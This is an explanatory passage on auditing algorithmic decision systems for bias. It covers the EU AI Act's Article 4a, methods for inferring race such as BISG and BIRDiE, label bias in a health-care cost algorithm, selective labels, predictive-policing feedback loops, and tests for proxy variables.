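European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to use such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this article, which took effect in late July 2026, well before the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

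The AI Act already had a similar permission, but only for developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces that wording to the Council and the European Parliament, which raised the European Commission's proposed standard of mere necessity. An organisation that relies on the article must meet six conditions:

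- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
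- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Sex and age are not special categories, so an audit that covers only those attributes doesn't need Article 4a and falls under ordinary data protection rules. The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with the use of an intermediary, and an organisation would need legal advice before letting an outside auditor see individual records. The deletion rule may also require an organisation to collect the data again for a later audit. Article 4a permits the use of this data but doesn't oblige anyone to disclose their ethnic origin, so European auditors still have to deal with non-response.

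### Inferring race from a name and an address

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later used it to support a $98 million case against Ally, a car lender. It combines two facts about a person, surname *s* and place of residence *g*, to estimate the probability that they belong to group *r*. Bayes' rule gives

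P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*r*) × P(*s*, *g* | *r*) ÷ P(*s*, *g*)

where the vertical bar means "given". No public table shows how common every surname is in every neighbourhood for each race, so BISG assumes that surname and place are independent within each group. The middle term then splits in two:

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) is proportional to P(*r*) × P(*s* | *r*) × P(*g* | *r*)

Census tables supply all three terms. The auditor multiplies them for each group and divides by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

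Take an applicant called Marlow who lives in South, in the town from the hiring example. Groups A and B are the same size, and 20% of A and 80% of B live in South. Suppose 3 in 1,000 members of A and 1 in 1,000 members of B have the surname Marlow.

- Group A: 0.5 × 0.003 × 0.2 = 0.0003
- Group B: 0.5 × 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0004

The total is 0.0007, so the probability is 43% for A and 57% for B. The surname alone would have given 75% for A, and the address alone 80% for B.

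The independence assumption requires that the Marlows in group A are no more likely to live in South than other members of A. It fails when relatives live near one another or when categories are too broad. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the American census category "Asian", which combines people of Indian, Chinese, Filipino and other origins, who have different surnames and tend to live in different places. An Asian American called Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. McCartan and colleagues still find the probabilities generally accurate in practice. They advise using the racial make-up of the people under study for P(*r*) when it is known, since the make-up of a firm's applicants may differ from the nation's.

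BISG also needs data that few countries have. Even the US Census Bureau publishes race by surname only for names that appear at least 100 times, and only for a few broad categories. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) replaces the census table with lists of typical surnames for each group, which a language model can generate. A list alone is a poor guide to group membership. The paper's list of Asian surnames included Lee, for example, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black. The method therefore also uses where each group lives and where similar names occur. It performed about as well as BISG on US voter files and also worked on Lebanese voter records, where the groups were religious sects.

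### Labels, weights and the damage from errors

An auditor can use these probabilities to label each person with their most likely group, which puts Marlow in B. Alternatively, the auditor can count each person partly in each group, using the probabilities as weights, so Marlow counts as 0.43 of a person in A and 0.57 in B. The selection rate for B is then the sum of the selected people's B weights divided by the sum of everyone's B weights.

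Assigning each person a single race based on BISG probabilities discards the uncertainty in those probabilities. When Chasalow and colleagues labelled Florida voters this way, they overestimated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and underestimated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced those errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Wrong labels can hide a disparity. Return to the employer that selects 60% of A and 40% of B. Suppose that 90% of the people the auditor labels A really belong to A, that 65% of those labelled B really belong to B, and that the errors are unrelated to who was selected. The auditor sees these rates:

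- Labelled A: 0.90 × 60% + 0.10 × 40% = 58%
- Labelled B: 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 60% = 47%

The ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.81, so the system passes the four-fifths rule. Chasalow and colleagues show that, in general, labels of this kind shrink the measured gap by a fraction equal to the sum of the two error shares. Here that sum is 45% (10% plus 35%), so a gap of 20 points appears as 11. An auditor who knew the error shares, perhaps from a survey of some of the applicants, could recover the true gap by dividing 11 by 0.55 (1 minus 0.45).

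That correction fails when the errors are related to the outcome, and such errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose an auditor of the original hiring example has only addresses. Every northerner then has an 80% probability of belonging to A, and every southerner an 80% probability of belonging to B. The auditor examines first the managers' past decisions and then the model's decisions with the cut-off of 0.5:

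| | Managers: A, B and ratio | Model: A, B and ratio |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 40%, 20%, 0.50 | 40%, 10%, 0.25 |
| Likeliest-group labels | 36%, 24%, 0.67 | 50%, 0%, 0 |
| Probability weights | 34%, 26%, 0.79 | 40%, 10%, 0.25 |

Because the managers ignored district, the labeling errors are unrelated to their decisions within each group, so the labels understate their bias. The model does use district, and the errors widen its apparent gap from 30 points to 50. All the B applicants it selects live in North, where the auditor labels them A, and it rejects all the A applicants in South, where the auditor labels them B. In a similar example, Chen and colleagues show a lender's true gap of 40 points appearing as 100.

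Weights give the right answer for the model and the worst answer for the managers. They are accurate if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. This is true for the model, which selects the same share of both groups within each district. The managers, however, hired A applicants at twice the rate of B applicants in the same district, so 89% of the northerners they hired belonged to A. The weights count every northerner as 80% A, whether hired or not.

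An auditor of a model has an advantage here over an auditor of human decisions, because a human decision-maker may have seen the applicant's face, which no dataset records. Chen and colleagues observe that the condition must hold if the probabilities take account of every input the model uses, because nothing else affects the output. But it is difficult to get accurate group probabilities for every combination of inputs.

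Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications that included self-reported race, inferring race from the racial make-up of each applicant's neighbourhood. Labels overstated the gaps in approval between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weights understated them. Many auditors label only people whose probability exceeds an arbitrary threshold and drop the rest. Raising that threshold from 50% to 90% made the overstatement larger and increased the share of applicants dropped from 6.5% to 63%. An audit report that uses labels should therefore give results for several thresholds.

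### Car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues examined what happens when an auditor uses inferred race in a regression, a common method in fair-lending cases. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters with self-reported race from the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium quoted for a standard driver of a 2017 Honda Accord with the same ZIP code, age group and sex. They then inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, and labelled each voter with the most likely group.

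Of the voters the method labelled white, 86% were white, and of those it labelled Black, 74% were Black. But it labelled nearly a third of all Black voters white.

To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, Xin and colleagues replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported race and compared those averages across the inferred labels. They then repeated the comparison with the premiums they had originally assigned. The table gives the extra premium relative to white voters, in dollars a month:

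| | Self-reported race | Inferred race, mixing only | Inferred race, assigned premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |

Mixing alone shrank every gap, because white voters, who had the lowest average premiums, ended up in the other groups. With the assigned premiums, the gap for Black voters came out 29% too large, while the Hispanic and Asian gaps stayed too small. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and the income, poverty and unemployment of the ZIP code, the gap for Black voters was still 31% too large ($2.27 instead of $1.74).

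The overstatement arises because location affects both the race label and the premium. Labelling errors varied with a ZIP code's racial make-up, and the errors this make-up did not explain were still correlated with premiums. The design probably strengthens the effect, because premiums in this dataset vary only by ZIP code, age and sex. The study therefore cannot show how inferred race would perform with the prices insurers quote to individuals, but it does show that one set of labels can overstate one group's disadvantage and understate another's.

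### Bounds on the disparity

Kallus and colleagues are more cautious and calculate every disparity consistent with the data. The auditor has one dataset with decisions, names and addresses, and another with names, addresses and race. Together, the datasets show how many people in a neighbourhood were selected and how many belong to each racial group, but not how many of those selected belong to each group.

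The limits on the gap in selection rates come from counting how many people from each group the managers could have hired. In the hiring example, North has 800 A applicants and 200 B applicants, and the managers hired 360 northerners. At most 200 of those hired can be from B, so between 160 and 360 are from A. South has 200 A applicants and 800 B applicants, and the managers hired 240 southerners, of whom between 0 and 200 are from A. Overall, the managers hired between 160 and 560 people from A, and the rest of the 600 from B. The gap in selection rates is therefore between 28 points in favour of B and 52 points in favour of A. The true gap is 20 points in favour of A, but an auditor can't tell from district alone which group the managers favoured.

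The same calculation is more useful for the model, which hired 500 northerners and nobody from South. At least 300 of them must be from A, so the gap is between 10 and 50 points in A's favour and the impact ratio is at most 0.67. The auditor can therefore report a disparity without knowing any individual's group. The model hires every qualified northerner and nobody else, so an auditor who also knows who is qualified, and what share of qualified northerners belongs to each group, can calculate the exact gap, which is 30 points.

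These bounds rest on only one substantial assumption, that both datasets describe the same population, or at least that people with the same name and address have the same group probabilities in both. This may not hold when national census figures are used for applicants to a specialised job. Because the method assumes so little, the range is often wide. Kallus and colleagues tried it on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to predict race. The ranges all contained the true disparity, but they also contained zero. The public mortgage data had no surnames, which might have narrowed them. In a second test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race and the right dose much better. The bounds were then narrow enough to show that a dosing algorithm was less likely to identify Asian patients who needed a high dose than other patients who needed one.

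### Correcting the estimate with surnames

Producing a single corrected figure requires a stronger assumption. McCartan and colleagues' method, Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. If so, any difference in outcomes between surnames in one neighbourhood must come from their different racial make-up.

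Suppose two surnames are equally common in one district of the hiring example. Group A makes up 90% of the applicants with the first surname and 10% of those with the second. The managers hired 40% of A and 20% of B, so they hired 38% of the applicants with the first surname and 22% of those with the second. The share belonging to A differs by 80 points between the two surnames, and the hiring rate differs by 16 points. Dividing 16 by 0.8 gives the true gap of 20 points between A and B. BIRDiE fits a statistical model that uses all the surnames and neighbourhoods together.

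McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voters, whose race they knew. The true gap between Black and white voters' rates of Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated 24.1 points, and BIRDiE estimated 48.5 from the same probabilities.

The assumption fails if decision-makers react to the surname itself, which is a serious concern in hiring. Suppose a recruiter ignores group membership but hires 40% of applicants with the first surname and 20% of those with the second. The true gap between A and B is then 16 percentage points, but the same calculation gives 25. Broad racial categories can also break the assumption, and McCartan and colleagues propose adjustments that use data on more specific ethnic groups.

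Using location to estimate race can also bias the measured disparity. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) suggests estimating race from surname alone when location is known to affect approval in ways the method does not handle. This avoids the bias but makes the disparity estimate less precise, so it suits a large lender better than an employer with 2,000 applicants.

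## Checking the training data: what was recorded, about whom and by whom

Once an auditor knows each person's group, or has a usable estimate of it, they can examine the model's training data. The target label needs the closest attention, because label bias made the district variable harmful in the hiring example. Three other faults can cause harm: missing outcomes for rejected people, records that reflect the system's own earlier decisions, and groups with few examples.

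### Documentation

For each column of data, the documentation should state who recorded it, for what purpose, by what instrument or rule, and whom it leaves out. Most published templates for documenting datasets are filled in with descriptions rather than measurements. Ceccon and colleagues propose adding a "Data Bias Profile" of three figures: the difference in size between the groups, an estimate of label bias, and how well the inputs predict the protected attribute.

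An instrument can be less accurate for one group than for others. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a review, mentions pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin and have given systematically biased readings by race. Some groups can also be less able to supply information. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a model of disease risk that uses family history, which is less complete for some racial groups than for others. A version without race as an input could not allow for these gaps, so it underestimated the risk of Black participants. They made up 66% of the half it ranked highest, compared with 74% in a version that included race.

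Auditors should also ask how many people were excluded from the data before training or testing, and any audit report should compare them with the people who remained. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) describe an evaluation at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. They excluded 31,470 of 145,781 patients because their race, sex, neighbourhood data or risk score was missing, and found no substantive difference between these patients and the rest.

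### How to examine a target label

An auditor can test a label for bias in four steps:

1. *Write down what the organisation wants to know*, such as which patients will be sickest next year. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, argue that an audit should also name who chose the objective and which alternatives they considered.
2. *Write down what the label records*, such as total medical spending.
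3. *List what must happen for one to become the other.* An illness leads to spending only if the patient seeks care, gets an appointment and receives treatment. Groups can differ at each point.
4. *Compare the label with an independent measure, group by group.* The measure should not depend on the same chain of events.

Speeding tickets illustrate the fourth step. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite a study that estimated actual speeding from the movement of mobile phones. Police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods, even after the researchers adjusted for how much people sped there.

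Often no independent measure exists. For example, nobody has a full record of offences to check arrests against. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compare two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offenders. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher score.

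The researchers then took 25,918 real felony arrests and simulated later offending under a range of assumptions. Adding neighbourhood to the model improved its predictions of offending under some assumptions and worsened them under others. The arrest records could not show which assumption was right.

### The algorithm that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known test of a target label. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for "care management" programmes, which offer extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. The researchers obtained one such algorithm's scores for 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients of a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's inputs, its target label and the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the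 programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those in the top 45% to their doctors for consideration.

The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs. Its inputs were a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers compared patients who had the same score. At the threshold for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Diagnoses are an imperfect check because people who see doctors less often also get fewer diagnoses, but that would tend to hide illness among Black patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

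An auditor who had compared the scores only with later spending would have found almost nothing wrong, because the algorithm predicted spending, its label, about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later spending per patient was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If, for example, each condition led to $2,000 of spending for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, a correct forecast of $8,000 would mean four conditions for the white patient and five for the Black patient. Everyone in the study was insured, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, lower trust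 in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

The researchers used a simulation to measure the effect on admission to the programme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Training on other labels

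The simulation is easy to mistake for the effect of choosing a better label. Ragnedda and Ruiu, for example, write that replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have produced the 46.5%. But the simulation selected patients by race and by how ill they actually turned out to be, which no algorithm could know in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues tested other labels separately, by training three new models on the hospital's data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

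| Target label | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Replacing the cost label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. A health system that mainly wants to save money might therefore prefer a cost label, and an auditor should ask it to say so openly.

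Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

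### What health systems did next

In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate that many of the biased health care algorithms were still in use and that developers were selling predictors of cost as predictors of "health needs".

UC Davis Health instead built a model that predicts unplanned hospital admissions and emergency visits. This label is closer to need, but the model still has to be tested for bias. The health system's own audit, by Gupta and colleagues, found that the model underestimated hospital use for several groups relative to white patients, including Black and Hispanic patients, and for people from the least healthy neighbourhoods.

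An organisation that cannot change its label may still be able to reduce the damage. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept future cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic details from the inputs. In a synthetic version of the hospital's data, the smaller model identified more Black patients, and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, at every programme size. Past spending helps predict future spending partly because it reflects who gets care easily.

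*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had checked at least some of their models for bias. The share that had checked all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57% in a year. How much protection this gives depends on the kind of check. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a label, because cost is well measured and predictable.

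The same problem affects any test on data that share the label's bias. Ceccon and colleagues warn that label bias is likely to go unnoticed when developers split one biased dataset into training and test sets. They propose checking whether a model separates favourable from unfavourable outcomes less well in the disadvantaged group, which requires no outside data. When they deliberately corrupted that group's labels, this gap widened in nearly every dataset. But a gap can also appear when the labels are correct, because outcomes can be harder to predict in one group. The check would also probably have missed the bias in the health algorithm, where the distorted label was as predictable for Black patients as for white ones.

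An outside measure does not have to cover everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true outcome for a subset of people when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that its method, AEquity, could identify the least biased of the three labels in the table from the records of 1,024 patients.

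### Selective labels

Obermeyer and colleagues could see costs and illnesses for every patient, whatever the score. Lenders and employers usually see outcomes only for the applicants they select. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects predictions of reoffending, since a court learns whether people reoffend in the community only if it releases them.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 700 people in each group would repay. Its loan officers are stricter with the second group:

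| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Received a loan | 800 | 400 |
| Repaid | 650 | 360 |
| Repayment rate among borrowers | 81% | 90% |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 50 | 340 |

A real auditor would have the first three rows but not the last. Every label in those three rows is correct, but the auditor could not tell from them that the groups are equally creditworthy. If all the refused applicants would have defaulted, 65% of the first group and 36% of the second would repay. If all of them would have repaid, the figures would be 85% and 96%.

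A model trained on the borrowers can err in either direction. Perhaps the officers lent to people without a credit history only when they knew the family, but did not record this. Such people then repay well in the data, so the model recommends loans to strangers who will not repay. If the officers refused everyone without a credit history, the model has no examples of them and must extrapolate from people who may be quite different.

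An auditor can check what share of each group has a known outcome, and whether the refused applicants resemble the borrowers in the recorded inputs. The same file will not show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. To find out, the lender could make small loans to a random sample of them, or obtain records of loans they got elsewhere. If the lender assigned applications to officers at random, an auditor could also look at how well loans were repaid by people whom lenient officers accepted and strict ones would have refused.

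### Feedback loops

The problem grows when developers retrain a model on the results of its own decisions. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from public health data. Estimated drug use was spread across the city roughly in line with population, but drug arrests were concentrated in neighbourhoods with more non-white and low-income residents. An American Mathematical Society column quotes their finding that some neighbourhoods had "about 200 times more drug-related arrests" than others. Lum and Isaac then ran the police records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading predictive policing product, and found that it would have sent police disproportionately to Black and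 Latino neighbourhoods.

The Markup (2021) notes that the study used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and that independent reviews are rare because the companies have not released their raw data. Others objected that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum answers in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. Drug offences are still close to a worst case, because they rarely have a victim who calls the police, so most records depend on where officers go.

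*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with a simple model. An urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, coloured by district. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

Take two districts, East and West. A patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to East and 20% of visits to West, so East has a third of the crime. The police begin with 10 recorded crimes in each district and send out 100 patrols a round, divided in proportion to the records. On average, the following happens:

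| Round | Patrols: East, West | Crimes found: East, West |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 5, 10 |
| 2 | 43, 57 | 4, 11 |
| 3 | 38, 62 | 4, 12 |
| 10 | 24, 76 | 2, 15 |
| 100 | 8, 92 | 1, 18 |

The division of patrols passes the correct split of 33 to 67 between the fourth and fifth rounds and keeps shifting toward West. West gains both because each patrol finds more crime there and because it receives more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate, even when the rates are 10% and 11%. If the rates are equal, the long-run division depends on the initial records and chance, and the police never learn that the districts are alike.

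Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the records regardless of where police patrol. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, East would settle at 27% of patrols if these reports carried half the weight in the data and at 9% if they carried a tenth, both below the correct 33%.

An auditor with patrol logs can divide the number of crimes found by the number of visits. In the example, this gives 10% and 20% in every round, however lopsided the totals become. The calculation is a fair comparison only if a patrol is equally likely to notice an offence in either district. If officers search more people per visit in West, their records will show more crime there even if the true rates are the same, and only a source outside the police, such as a survey, could reveal this. The auditor should also separate crimes that residents reported from those that officers found, and check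 whether the system's past recommendations determined where the data came from.

### Under-representation

A group with few training examples can get a worse model because training minimises the total number of errors. Suppose an employer has records of 950 majority workers and 50 minority workers who all took an aptitude test. Majority workers do the job well if they scored at least 60. Minority workers took the test in their second language and do well if they scored at least 50. In each group, 20% scored between 50 and 59.

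A cut-off of 60 misjudges 10 people, all from the minority, while a cut-off of 50 misjudges 190, all from the majority. A model without data on group membership will therefore use 60. The small number of minority examples matters here only because a test score means something different for them. If 60 were the right cut-off for both groups, the developers could delete all 50 minority records and get the same model.

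This may explain why under-representation did so little harm in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues. In eight comparisons between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, they measured how much more often a model recognised favourable cases in the advantaged group. When they removed 80% of the disadvantaged group from the training data, this gap hardly changed. When they removed the whole group, the gap grew significantly in two comparisons, shrank significantly in one and did not change significantly in the other five.

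Wrong labels did more harm than missing records. In an income dataset, the gap between men and women was 8 percentage points. It rose to 21 points when the researchers removed every woman from the training data, and also when they kept all the women but marked a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners. It reached 55 points when they mislabelled every high-earning woman.

In six of the eight comparisons with a fifth of the favourable labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely gave a smaller gap than including it. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving any group out. They do suggest that collecting more records from a group helps little if the same biased process produces the labels.

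Ceccon and colleagues caution against using their results to justify neglecting inclusion. One exception was a set of chest X-rays in which women made up nearly half of the data. Removing the women's data made the model worse for women. An auditor's next dataset may also contain a group for whom the inputs mean something different.

An auditor can test whether a group has too few examples by counting them, separately for favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and then retraining the model with fewer and fewer of them. If the group's errors rise steeply, more data would probably help, but if they barely change, a shortage of examples is probably not the main problem. The auditor can't learn anything from either result about people who are missing from the dataset entirely. Where good records of a small group are scarce, Ceccon and colleagues recommend saving them for testing, because without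 them nobody can measure how well the model works for that group.

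## Finding proxy variables and measuring what the model does with them

An auditor looking for proxies needs to find out how much a variable reveals about group membership (*proxy capacity*) and, separately, whether the model's output depends on that information (*proxy use*). Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that modern software could probably predict skin colour from a set of face photographs, but that not every system trained on those photographs uses the information against anyone.

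Similarly, in the hiring example, an applicant's district predicts their group equally well whether or not the managers were prejudiced, but the model gives district weight only if they were.

### How much one variable reveals

The simplest measure is correlation, which is 0 when two variables have no straight-line relationship and 1 or −1 when that relationship is perfect. District and group have a correlation of 0.6. Another common measure, mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Knowing an applicant's district removes 28% of the uncertainty about their group.

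Both measures are averages over everyone in the data, so they can miss a variable that reveals group membership for only some people. Weerts and colleagues calculated mutual information for the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The variable with the highest score for sex, 0.271, was each person's relationship to the head of the household. That score is about 43% of the possible maximum, even though all but one of the 19,716 "husbands" were men and all but three of the 2,331 "wives" were women. The average is lower because other values, such as "not in family", are weak predictors of sex. A table of counts, with a row for each group and a column for each value, makes such a pattern easy to see.

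A strong pattern in a small group can also mislead. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to support a general conclusion.

### Predicting group membership from all the inputs

Variables that reveal little separately can reveal a lot in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that admitted only boys until a certain year. Attendance alone may reveal little about a person's sex, because the school now has many female graduates, and age alone may also reveal little. But anyone who attended the school and is old enough to have graduated before it admitted girls must be a man.

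In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), Feldman, Friedler and colleagues proposed a check that can catch such combinations. The auditor trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from all the inputs together, then measures its *balanced error rate*, the average of its error rates in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy is misleading when one group is small. If 95% of applicants belong to group A, a model that always answers "A" is wrong for only 5% of people, but its balanced error rate is 50%, the same as a coin flip.

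Feldman and colleagues connect this rate to the four-fifths rule by treating a selection decision as a guess about group. Suppose a rule selects 40% of A and 10% of B. Someone who guesses "A" for everyone selected and "B" for everyone rejected is wrong about 60% of A and 10% of B, a balanced error rate of 35%. Unequal selection therefore requires inputs that reveal something about group. If *β* is the selection rate for the disadvantaged group, an impact ratio of 0.8 or less is possible only if some predictor achieves a balanced error rate of at most

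1/2 − *β*/8

With *β* at 10%, the limit is 48.75%. District alone predicts group with an error rate of 20%, which is far enough below the limit to allow a large disparity. When few people are selected, even a predictor slightly better than a coin flip makes a disparity possible.

If the best available predictor does worse than the limit, the auditor has some assurance about any model built on those inputs. But a simple predictor may miss a combination that a complex hiring model would find, so Weerts and colleagues recommend checking with the same type of model that the organisation uses for its decisions. Searching many combinations also turns up some that predict group by chance, so the auditor should confirm any discovery on data not used in the search.

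Most real datasets will fail this check, because with enough inputs, some will predict race or sex. Failure shows that a model could use the data to discriminate, but not whether the organisation's model does.

### A test for the most revealing values

Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposed a test that looks for a variable's most revealing values instead of its average. Upstart funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods. The auditor divides the variable into regions, such as ten equal slices of the income range or the separate values of "occupation", and calculates what share of the people in each region belongs to the group. The test flags the variable if the share in any region is at least

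*T* = *Bπ* ÷ (1 − *π* + *Bπ*)

Here *π* is the group's share of all applicants and *B* is the strength of evidence the auditor requires. Evidence of strength 19 means group members are 19 times as likely as other people to fall in the region.

For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, with *B* set at 19, the threshold is 1.9 ÷ 2.8, or 0.68, so the test flags a variable if at least 68% of the people in some region belong to the group. For a group that makes up half of all applicants, the threshold is 0.95. Adjusting for group size matters because a fixed threshold of 0.95 would be equivalent to setting *B* at about 614 for a group that makes up 3% of applicants, and proxies for small groups would almost always go unflagged.

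Sharma tried the new test on artificial data in which group members were concentrated in one narrow range of a variable. Even when more than 90% of the people in that range belonged to the group, the variable's correlation with membership was 0.02. The test detected the concentration easily.

The test does much worse on the hiring example. South contains 80% of group B and 20% of group A, so the evidence is only 4. Because the groups are equal in size, setting *B* to 19 puts the threshold at 0.95. Only 80% of southerners belong to group B, so the test does not flag district, the one variable through which the model harmed that group. If *B* is 3, the threshold falls to 0.75 and the test flags district.

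Sharma uses a threshold of 19 as an illustration and 3 in an example with census data, and leaves the choice to the organisation. One suggestion is to use variables that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points, but an industry's existing habits would then be judged by a standard based on those same habits. An audit report should at least give the strength of evidence for every variable, so that readers can apply a stricter threshold.

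Even a well-chosen threshold measures only capacity. The biased labels and the hard cut-off, which made district so harmful, do not enter the formula.

The test also has practical limits. The highest share among many small regions will often be high by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval. Estimating race with BISG pulls the shares towards the average. BISG estimates also cannot be used to test ZIP codes, because they depend on address. The test checks one variable at a time, so it would miss the combination of school and age.

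### Whether the model uses the information

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) define proxy use in terms of a model's *components*, the intermediate steps in its calculation. A model has proxy use if at least one component is both associated with the protected attribute and able to change the output.

For example, a bank might know its applicants' ZIP codes, two of which are mainly white and two mainly Black. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, the step "lives in one of these two ZIP codes" is a proxy for race and decides the outcome. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, the same kind of step gives no information about race. ZIP code still has high proxy capacity, meaning it could stand in for race, but the bank doesn't use it that way.

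A more devious bank could favour white areas and hide this by also making offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are unlikely to accept. Its approval rates could then be equal for both races, and an auditor who saw only those rates would miss the proxy. Datta and colleagues' definition still identifies it, because the step that sorts applicants by area remains in the model.

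To measure a component's influence, the auditor intervenes on it:

1. Take an applicant and record the model's decision.
2. Replace the component's value with that of another applicant chosen at random, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Run the model again and record whether the decision changes.
4. Repeat for many pairs. The influence is the share of pairs in which the decision changes.

In the hiring example, the component is district. Half of all applicants are qualified, and a randomly chosen district has a 50% chance of differing from the applicant's own. The decision therefore changes in 25% of pairs, or 50% if the auditor looks only at qualified applicants. If the managers had hired 60% of each group's qualified applicants, the result would be zero.

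The auditor should measure how changing a variable affects scores as well as decisions. With the cut-off at 0.45, a qualified applicant's district has no influence on whether the model shortlists them. But changing the district still moves their score between 0.72 and 0.48, and recruiters who work down the list from the top will act on that difference.

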